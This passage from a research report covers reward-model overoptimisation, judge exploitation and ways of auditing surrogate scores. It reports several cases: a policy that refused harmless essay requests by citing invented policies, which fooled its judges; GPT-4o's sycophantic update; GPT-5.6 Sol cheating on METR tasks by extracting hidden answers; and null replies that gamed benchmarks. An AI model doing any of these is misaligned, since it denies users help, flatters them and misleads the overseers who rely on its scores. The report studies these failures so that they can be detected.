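Measuring these failures requires many outcomes at many levels of optimisation, and human labels are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the true outcome. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies by marking the reply it scored higher in each pair. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

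The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas described the gain R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α controls the initial rise and β the decline. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 before testing how well it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

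Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

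Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same effect, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two. The methods looked more alike when the true score was plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher true score at its peak. Best-of-n selection only picks from replies the original model produced, so the decline in the true score must come from replies that the proxy scores too highly. Under reinforcement learning, unfamiliar replies may also contribute, and the curves alone aren't enough to separate the two causes.

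*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits *direct alignment* methods, which train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. The outcome was the win rate as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their theory treats the problem as choosing among normally distributed rewards, and it bounds the achievable gain by

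σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra optimisation cannot raise the bound any further. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

In the experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the optimiser could select from up to 8,192 replies per prompt. The peak gain followed √(log M) closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99. When random noise changed a third of the labels, R² was still about 0.95 to 0.96. The peak gain therefore grows slowly with M, since 500 times as much data raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

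Aouad and colleagues located each peak by looking at the gold score, which a team without outcome labels could not do. Both of their optimisers, best-of-n selection and exponential reweighting, worked on a fixed pool of base replies. The derivation above shows that neither can change the link for a given prompt. Their law therefore describes errors among replies that the base policy already produces. They leave tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

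True performance does not always decline under optimisation. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on public pools of 32 replies per prompt, from four base policies on five kinds of task with checkable answers. Failures at the top of the score range were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems with 256 answers each, none of four reward models showed a reliable decline when scoring the question and answer together. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answers to the harder problem set, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by six percentage points at n = 256. These results are reassuring about selection at moderate n, but pools of this size would rarely reveal a flaw that occurs once in 1,000 replies.

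### How the errors are distributed

Whether the curve turns down depends on which replies the judge's largest errors favour. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, picture best-of-n selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of both groups are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, then a little selection helps and a lot hurts. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

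n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. Halving the difference in standard deviations to 0.25 raises n* to about 3,000. A judge can therefore look safe in every test that is practical to run and still fail at a larger n. The formula gives the n at which the two maxima are equal, which is not exactly where accuracy peaks.

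Gui and colleagues derive similar results for a score that equals a bounded outcome plus an error. When the error is independent of the outcome, the effect of strong selection depends on the error's tail. With normally distributed errors, best-of-n keeps improving the outcome towards its maximum. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, the outcome levels off below that maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, whose extremes are much more common, the outcome eventually returns to the base policy's average, because a very high score is then almost always due to a huge error, whatever the quality of the reply. This decline may start only at a large n, and in one of their simulations with heavy-tailed errors the outcome was still rising at n = 512.

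Independence between the error and the true goal is a strong assumption, and it fails when a judge rewards padding. If the scores of poor replies vary most, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n do worse than random selection. In one simulation where this happened, the judge still ranked 83 per cent of reply pairs correctly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) works through a case where the error tends to be larger when the true goal is smaller. Optimising the score then drives the goal to zero and the error to infinity.

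### Why a KL penalty can fail

A KL penalty is meant to keep a policy close to the behaviour on which its reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail when the score has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a very high score falls more slowly than any exponential. For any target mean score, some policy then reaches it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

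The trick is to leave almost every reply alone. Suppose a base reply scores above t with probability t⁻³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion replies. A new policy writes such a reply once in 1,000 messages and otherwise copies the base policy. Its mean score rises by at least about 1. The KL divergence is approximately

0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.000000001) − 0.001 ≈ 0.013,

which is tiny. Aiming for scores above a million, once in a million messages, gives the same rise for a divergence of about 0.00003. If the extra points are pure error, the customer gains nothing. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, the first of these changes would cost about 1 unit of divergence instead of 0.013, so a penalty could limit it.

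Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training won't necessarily find such policies, even though they exist. They also prove a positive result for cases where the outcome and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the outcome has no upper limit. In those cases, the policy that maximises the penalised score can reach any true outcome once the penalty is weak enough. Unlike the result about policies with almost no divergence, this one requires independence, and they doubt that real errors are independent.

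They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that exploit the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha. A policy that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. A judge that scores between 0 and 1 has no heavy tail in the strict sense, and they name bounding the reward as one remedy. However, selecting by a bounded score can still be unsafe, as the flawed reply with a score of 1.0 showed.

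Best-of-n selection is less exposed to this problem because it cannot combine an enormous score with almost no divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the mean score of the selected reply grows at most like a power of log n for sub-Weibull scores, a class that includes some heavy tails but excludes power laws. This result bounds the score but not the true outcome. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the shape of the score distribution near its maximum to analyse how far selection amplifies error. The scores alone can show how many replies are near the maximum, but judging whether those replies are good still requires outcome labels.

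### Proxies that correlate under one policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy relative to a base policy, because people usually design a reward with some typical behaviour in mind. A score is an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. A policy that maximised average speed made automated cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers stuck behind the automated cars never got on.

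Their main theorem bounds the damage. Scale the score and the outcome so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The score then equals rY + √(1 − r²)·N, where N also has standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with Y under the base policy. When a new policy raises the mean score, part of the rise comes from Y and part from N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of N can't rise by more than √χ², where

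χ² = E_π[π(a | x)/π₀(a | x) − 1]

is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base policy. Rearranging gives

gain in outcome ≥ (1/r) · (gain in score − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The theorem requires that the new policy never takes an action to which the base policy gives zero probability. Its bound assumes the worst link between score and outcome that is consistent with their correlation, so a policy may still improve the outcome when the bound does not guarantee that it will.

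Applied to best-of-n selection for a single prompt, the bound shows how little a correlation guarantees. The divergence is χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If scores are normally distributed, the bound guarantees an improvement only when r exceeds 0.21 at n = 2, 0.76 at n = 16 and 0.99 at n = 1,000. (The judge with one flawed reply in 1,000 has r = 0.994, but its evenly spread scores leave less room for a gain, and at n = 1,000 the bound guarantees it nothing.)

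The theorem is a reason to penalise the square root of the chi-squared divergence (√χ²) instead of the KL divergence. A reply that the new policy makes 1,000 times more likely counts as log 1,000, or about 7, in the KL average but as 999 in the chi-squared average. The policy that wrote a one-in-a-billion reply once in 1,000 messages has a KL divergence of only 0.013 but a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000, so the new penalty would rule it out.

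Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare how often the optimised policy and the base policy reach each situation and take each action there, rather than comparing only their individual actions. In a task with many steps, small differences in each action can add up to very different situations. For example, a controller that gives diabetic patients slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy on each action, but the patients' glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the changed penalty is the same as comparing the replies.

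The table gives the median true reward over five training runs in each environment. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
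| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, optimisation left every policy worse than the base policy. With the chi-squared penalty, every policy did better than the base policy. Most of the chi-squared penalty's advantage seems to come from comparing situations, because a KL penalty on situations and actions did almost as well on glucose, and a KL penalty on situations alone did best on the pandemic task. For the chatbot, the gap between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between KL runs. The results are also slightly optimistic for every method, because they use the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which a developer could not observe. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues did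 not train on it directly because a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the definition but, instead of using the penalty, trains the policy to do well under the least favourable reward that has correlation r with the proxy. The developer has to choose r, and the method protects the policy only if the true reward has that correlation with the proxy.

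*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at ICML 2026, argues that correlation is the wrong thing to examine. Its abstract compares optimising a surrogate to the feedback process in a Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine by adjusting the supply of steam to match demand. The optimisation stops being useful, according to the abstract, once improvements in the surrogate no longer match improvements in the target. The abstract reports no experiments, but the judge with one flawed reply in 1,000 illustrates the difference between correlation and matching improvements. That judge's scores correlate almost perfectly with outcomes under the base policy, yet going from 33 to 100 drafts raises the mean score while the mean outcome falls. The company can see its scores rise, but has to label some of the selected replies to detect the fall in outcomes.

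## Evidence from trained models, benchmarks and products

A score can overstate an outcome before anyone optimises it, so to show that optimisation caused a gap, researchers have to measure both the score and the outcome on the same system as optimisation proceeds. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on training models against checklists, explains that a fixed bias, which shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, can't explain why that judge's scores rise during training while a better judge's scores fall. Training experiments can supply this evidence, but reports on products and public benchmarks usually compare score and outcome at a single point, which reveals a gap but not its cause.

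### Training against judges that reason

Reinforcement learning works well on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. For essays or advice, which no program can check, a model judge supplies the reward instead. Some newer judges write out their reasoning before scoring, and they do better on standard tests of judging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges are also better to train against. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large model stood in for people.

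The surrogate was a score from 0 to 9 from a training judge, one of several Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The stand-in for the true outcome was the score from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open-weight OpenAI model that Liu and colleagues call the gold-standard judge. They used the gold-standard judge's scores for about 164,000 replies to train two kinds of judge. They trained the non-reasoning judges to output the gold-standard judge's score directly. They first trained the reasoning judges to imitate its written reasoning and scores, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for scores close to the gold-standard judge's.

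Liu and colleagues then trained three small language models for up to 1,200 steps, using a training judge's score as the reward. They tracked progress by scoring replies to 1,000 new prompts with both the training judge and the gold judge.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. The gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell, whatever the size of the training judge. A larger training judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. With the smallest, the gold score fell very low while the training score kept rising. In a test with the largest training judge, KL penalties at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 did not prevent the decline. The prompts and both judges stayed the same throughout, so training caused the gap between the two judges' scores.

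The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained against them also received nearly the maximum score from the training judge, but this time the gold score rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Liu and colleagues found the reason by reading the replies. One policy, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, had learned to refuse harmless requests. When the prompt asked for a 350-word essay on the habits of successful people, the reply cited a platform policy banning such essays, included invented text for that policy, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the reply a 9. Its instructions told it to check for replies crafted to win a high score, but it cleared this one. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 replies and consistently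 found the same strategy. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target it, without success.

The late jump in the gold score suggests that the policy learned the trick during training, and so that optimisation caused this failure too. The size of the failure is unknown because no people rated the replies. Still, a user who asks for an essay and gets a refusal based on an imaginary rule has received no help. An audit that used gpt-oss-120b for its oracle labels would have missed the problem, because the refusals misled that model as well.

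### Other judges made the same mistake

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a model judge compares each reply with one from a baseline model. Liu and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They tested the Llama policy described above and a second one they had trained with a reasoning judge that compares two replies instead of scoring one. The table gives style-adjusted win rates against the baseline, in per cent.

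| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy trained on comparisons | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy trained on single scores | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

On creative writing, both 8-billion-parameter policies did better than Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1. The policy trained on comparisons nearly matched o3 on both parts of the benchmark. Without the adjustment for style, it beat the baseline more than 97 per cent of the time on each part. Its replies contained repeated self-praise and extra requirements presented as part of the user's request, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as genuine.

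The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the starting models. The result therefore shows that a small model can learn to mislead an unfamiliar, stronger judge, but it does not show that training against a reasoning judge always has this effect.

### Agreement did not predict the result

Before using the judges for training, Liu and colleagues measured how well each one agreed with the gold judge on 738 ordinary examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is multiplied by 100 here, so 100 means perfect agreement.

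| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14 billion, non-reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4 billion, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8 billion, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Rises |

The gold score fell after optimisation against the judge with the highest agreement in the table, but rose after optimisation against the judge with the lowest. A team that chose its judge by agreement on ordinary replies would have learned nothing about how the judge would behave under optimisation.

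The gold score rose only when the judge had learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Judges that imitated shorter reasoning, averaging about 43 or 200 tokens instead of about 980, generally led to lower gold scores, and the shortest reasoning led to the most severe decline.

Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of the judge's reasoning may be critical. But the gold score could also have risen because the two judges make the same mistakes. A judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning may copy its blind spots, so a policy that learns to mislead that judge can also mislead the gold judge. Distinguishing these explanations would require labels from people, or from a judge that the policies could not mislead.

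### Training and tuning against checklists

Another way to train on open-ended tasks is to give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good reply should meet. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment with medical rubrics. A weak judge's verdicts on each criterion were the surrogate, and the verdicts of a panel of leading models stood in for the true outcome. As training went on, the share of criteria newly credited by the weak judge that the panel found unmet grew from 39 to 65 per cent. A fixed error rate in the judge would not produce this growth, which suggests that optimisation caused it.

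With a strong judge, the share of wrong credits did not grow in this way. But when judges, which were also models rather than people, compared replies without seeing the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's replies on 78.4 per cent of prompts. The rubric had apparently left out much of what makes a reply good, so scoring replies against it more accurately could not fix the problem.

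*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a reason for such failures. When a rubric adds up points, correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same as reminding them to drink water. The decision requires clinical reasoning that the model may lack, while the reminder is easy to produce. Maximising points therefore does not favour the decision over the reminder.

The paper tests this incentive by altering an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changes. Paraphrasing an answer moved the reward by only about one point. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward much more, but naming only the general topic did not raise it at all. The gap between reward and quality therefore exists before optimisation, which is likely to push answers towards naming specific items without analysing them.

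A revised prompt can also exploit a judge's flaws, as Wahi's example of preferred vocabulary showed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimiser that raised a judge's score by making every explanation begin with meaningless boilerplate full of the judge's favoured keywords.

The same paper also reports that the judge's verdicts matched human labels 80 per cent of the time on the 15 directories of code used to tune it, but 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. The drop came from tuning the judge on too small a sample, and it would have occurred even if nobody had optimised a policy against the judge.

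### Answers with no content

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) optimised a single fixed reply, unrelated to any question, until it scored 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 (the best verified model at the time scored 57.5), 83.0 per cent on Arena-Hard-Auto (against 82.6) and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench (against 8.96). They assumed, reasonably, that people would never prefer such a reply. Simple appeals to the judge won less than 1 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, so the gap between score and human preference came from deliberate optimisation. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) later reported that a grader of student answers rejected over 90 per cent of constant replies, but that test used a different grader and different replies, so it doesn't show that the older benchmarks are now safe.

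Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges accepted some empty answers even when given the correct solution, up to about 80 per cent of the time for the most vulnerable judges and 35 per cent for GPT-4o. They noticed the flaw when a policy in training collapsed to replies of fewer than 30 tokens and kept earning rewards. Optimisation caused that collapse, but their tests of other judges show only that those judges already had the same weakness. Retraining two judges with 20,000 extra examples of empty answers marked wrong cut acceptance to nearly zero, although the larger judge still accepted up to 5 per cent on one set of questions.

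A policy may never find a given weakness in its judge during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which previously published weaknesses a policy exploits when trained against a particular judge. It aims to let developers screen a judge before they train on it, since a list of known flaws doesn't show which ones will matter.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what the company had measured and why it released the update.

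OpenAI relied on surrogates at two stages. During training, it used several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Before the launch, it ran offline evaluations, which it treats as a proxy for a model's usefulness, and A/B tests that gave the new model to a small number of users. The true outcome was whether the model served its users well, including over a longer period and when they asked for personal advice. OpenAI's published rules for its models also discourage sycophancy.

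The company optimised the reward signals through reinforcement learning, but its account omits their weights and the amount of training. It also gives no figure for the rise in sycophancy or for any harm to users, so the size of the gap between the reward and the true outcome is unknown.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI decided to launch the model because the offline evaluations generally looked good and users in the A/B tests seemed to like it.

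The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early usage and users' reactions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the new signal probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Optimisation is therefore a likely cause, but the evidence is weaker than in the training experiments. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a comparison of training with and without the new signal. The update also included fresher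 data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

The A/B tests measured real people's reactions to the new model through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. Training had rewarded the same kind of rating, so a good result partly reflected what the company had already optimised. This made the tests less likely to catch what an automated score had missed. A rating given just after a flattering reply also doesn't show how the user fares a month later.

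OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and let testers' concerns block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase, so that users could report problems directly.

### Patches that pass tests but would not be merged

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems taken from 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch for each problem, and an automated grader runs tests on it. Passing the tests is a surrogate for what matters to the project's maintainers, who decide which code goes in: whether the patch is good enough to merge.

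METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates leading AI models, asked four active maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches written by five AI models, ranging from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100 per cent.

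METR used existing patches, with one attempt per problem, and did not optimise anything against the tests. The study does not report how far developers had trained the models to pass such tests.

After the adjustment, the average merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the average test score, with a standard error of 2.7. The gap was 34.9 points without the adjustment. These figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58 per cent of problems and that maintainers would have merged a patch for about 23 per cent, or about 40 per cent of the AI patches that passed.

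A calibration function learned from the human patches, all of which pass the tests, would give any passing patch a 68 per cent chance of being merged. That is nearly 30 points too high for the AI patches that passed. METR points out that the comparison is not entirely fair to the models. Human developers usually revise their work after feedback, while the agents had one attempt. A maintainer might also recognise a human patch that the project had already merged.

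METR found the gap between passing tests and acceptable code by asking the people who would have to maintain the code to review it. Their objections ranged from poor style to patches that broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. Since tests do not usually check style, some gap would exist even if nobody had trained models to pass them.

Other features of the review could have moved the result in either direction. Maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, which made the review less realistic. METR also asked them to ignore the usual requirement to add new tests, which made the AI patches easier to accept. The benchmark's grader can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that tests from public projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found a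 valid patch for only one.

The study shows a gap between test scores and merge rates but doesn't show that optimisation caused it. If developers were increasingly training models to pass tests at the expense of other qualities, merge rates should improve more slowly than test scores. They did, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to be evidence of a trend.

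A comparison of two models is just as inconclusive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without fixing the problem. This could be a sign of training aimed at the tests, but it could also be because the sample included more passing patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (51) than from the older model (30).

METR's results concern what a test score means when the models get neither better instructions nor a round of feedback. Either might fix many of the faults in their patches, and METR does not claim that the models cannot write patches that maintainers would accept.

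### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is METR's usual measure of how long a software task a model can complete. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

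The recorded result of each attempt was a surrogate for the true outcome, the model's ability to do the work within the rules. The two diverged because GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

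METR did not train the model on its tasks or select among attempts by their results. The optimisation came from the model itself, which looked for ways to raise its score during an attempt. METR's report does not establish whether OpenAI's training taught the model to do this. METR adds that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

The size of the gap depends on what METR does with the attempts in which it detected cheating.

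| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three use the same attempts by the same model. When the model cheats, nobody finds out whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the attempt as either a failure or a success assumes an answer. Discarding these attempts avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

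METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. The rule makes sense for someone who wants to know how often the model will do a task as asked. It is less suitable for measuring what the model can do, which was METR's main concern, because a model that takes a shortcut may also have been able to do the work. Any cheating that METR missed would also still count as success and raise the 11.3-hour estimate.

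METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and the estimate of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. METR judged the model's overall ability from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems on software and research tasks.

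This conclusion rests partly on information from OpenAI, the company under evaluation. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it understood the review to cover only confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

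The evidence therefore shows that the model caused a large gap by exploiting the tests, but not whether optimisation during training produced that behaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported other misconduct. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less misconduct. Developers who keep revising a model until their monitoring finds nothing may make it better at evading the monitoring. METR thinks outsiders could rule this out only with deep access to the developer's internal systems.

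## The transport test and its result on five policies

METR asked maintainers to review passing patches and found that many were unfit to merge. Liu and colleagues discovered that a high-scoring policy was refusing harmless requests when they read its replies. Neither problem was visible from the scores alone. The transport test makes this kind of check routine. A team obtains true outcomes for a small random sample of the new policy's responses, then tests whether the calibration function's errors on that sample average out to zero.

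Landesberg and Narayan built their method on the surrogate index, which the economists Athey, Chetty and colleagues described in 2019. A surrogate index is a rule, learned from one dataset, that predicts a long-term outcome from short-term measurements. Economists apply it to an experiment whose long-term outcomes are often still missing, so they have to assume that the rule also holds there. Developers of AI systems can test this assumption, because they can generate responses from a new policy at any time and pay to label a few of them.

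### From labels to a verdict

Suppose the support company has fitted its calibration function to labelled replies from the old assistant and wants to use the function for a new assistant. The transport test has five steps.

1. The new assistant answers a set of customer messages, and the same judge scores every reply under the same instructions as before.
2. The company draws an audit sample at random from these replies and phones the customers to learn the outcomes. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy.
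3. For each reply in the sample, the company subtracts the predicted outcome from the true one. This gives the residual.
4. It divides the mean residual by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the residuals divided by the square root of the number of labels. The result is the t statistic of a one-sample t-test.
5. It works out the p-value, the probability of a t statistic at least this far from zero if the true mean residual were zero. If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, the policy fails.

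The company can't reuse the old assistant's labels for this, because isotonic regression forces the residuals on those labels to average exactly zero. It also can't choose convenient cases. The documentation for *CJE*, the software package that accompanies the paper, warns that hand-picked cases and voluntary ratings can reverse a comparison without any sign of trouble. For instance, if satisfied customers are more likely to answer the phone, the residuals will look better than they should.

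An oracle label from GPT-5 costs about a fifth of a cent at the benchmark's prices. Labelling 50 responses from each of four new policies would add $0.44 to the $4.05 cost of the whole evaluation, and labelling 200 from each would add $1.76. Landesberg and Narayan estimate that audits add 10 to 20 per cent to the cost at first, which would pay for roughly 45 to 90 labels per policy. If humans did the labelling, the audit could easily become the largest expense.

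A team that tests several policies needs a stricter threshold for each. If four policies all transport perfectly and the tests are independent, a threshold of 0.05 gives a 19 per cent chance that at least one fails the test. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125 for four policies and keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 per cent. Landesberg and Narayan also allow the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the policies that fail.

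In most research, a stricter threshold makes it harder to announce a finding, but here it makes it easier for a policy to pass, because the test starts from the hypothesis that the rule still works.

### What the mean residual measures

The mean residual equals the error in the level claim, because the difference between two averages over the same responses is the average of the differences. With E′ for an average over the new policy's responses,

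E′[Y] − E′[f(S, X)] = E′[Y − f(S, X)] = E′[ε].

Since the audit sample is random, its mean residual is an unbiased estimate of this error.

The error can have two sources. Let μ₀(S, X) be the true average outcome at a given score and set of covariates under the base policy, and let μ′(S, X) be the same quantity under the new policy. Adding and subtracting μ₀ gives

E′[ε] = E′[μ′ − μ₀] + E′[μ₀ − f].

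The first term is the change in the link between score and outcome. The second is the error in the fitted rule, which would exist even if the link had not changed. Landesberg and Narayan note that the second term shrinks to zero as the number of base labels grows, leaving only the change in the link. This holds only if the rule can take the shape of the true link. For the judge where replies scored 3 did worse than replies scored 2, the link was the same under both policies, yet isotonic regression left a mean residual of −0.10 that more labels would not have removed.

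When f matches the base policy's link, the test's condition is weaker than Prentice's criterion, which makes μ′ equal to μ₀ everywhere, so both terms are zero.

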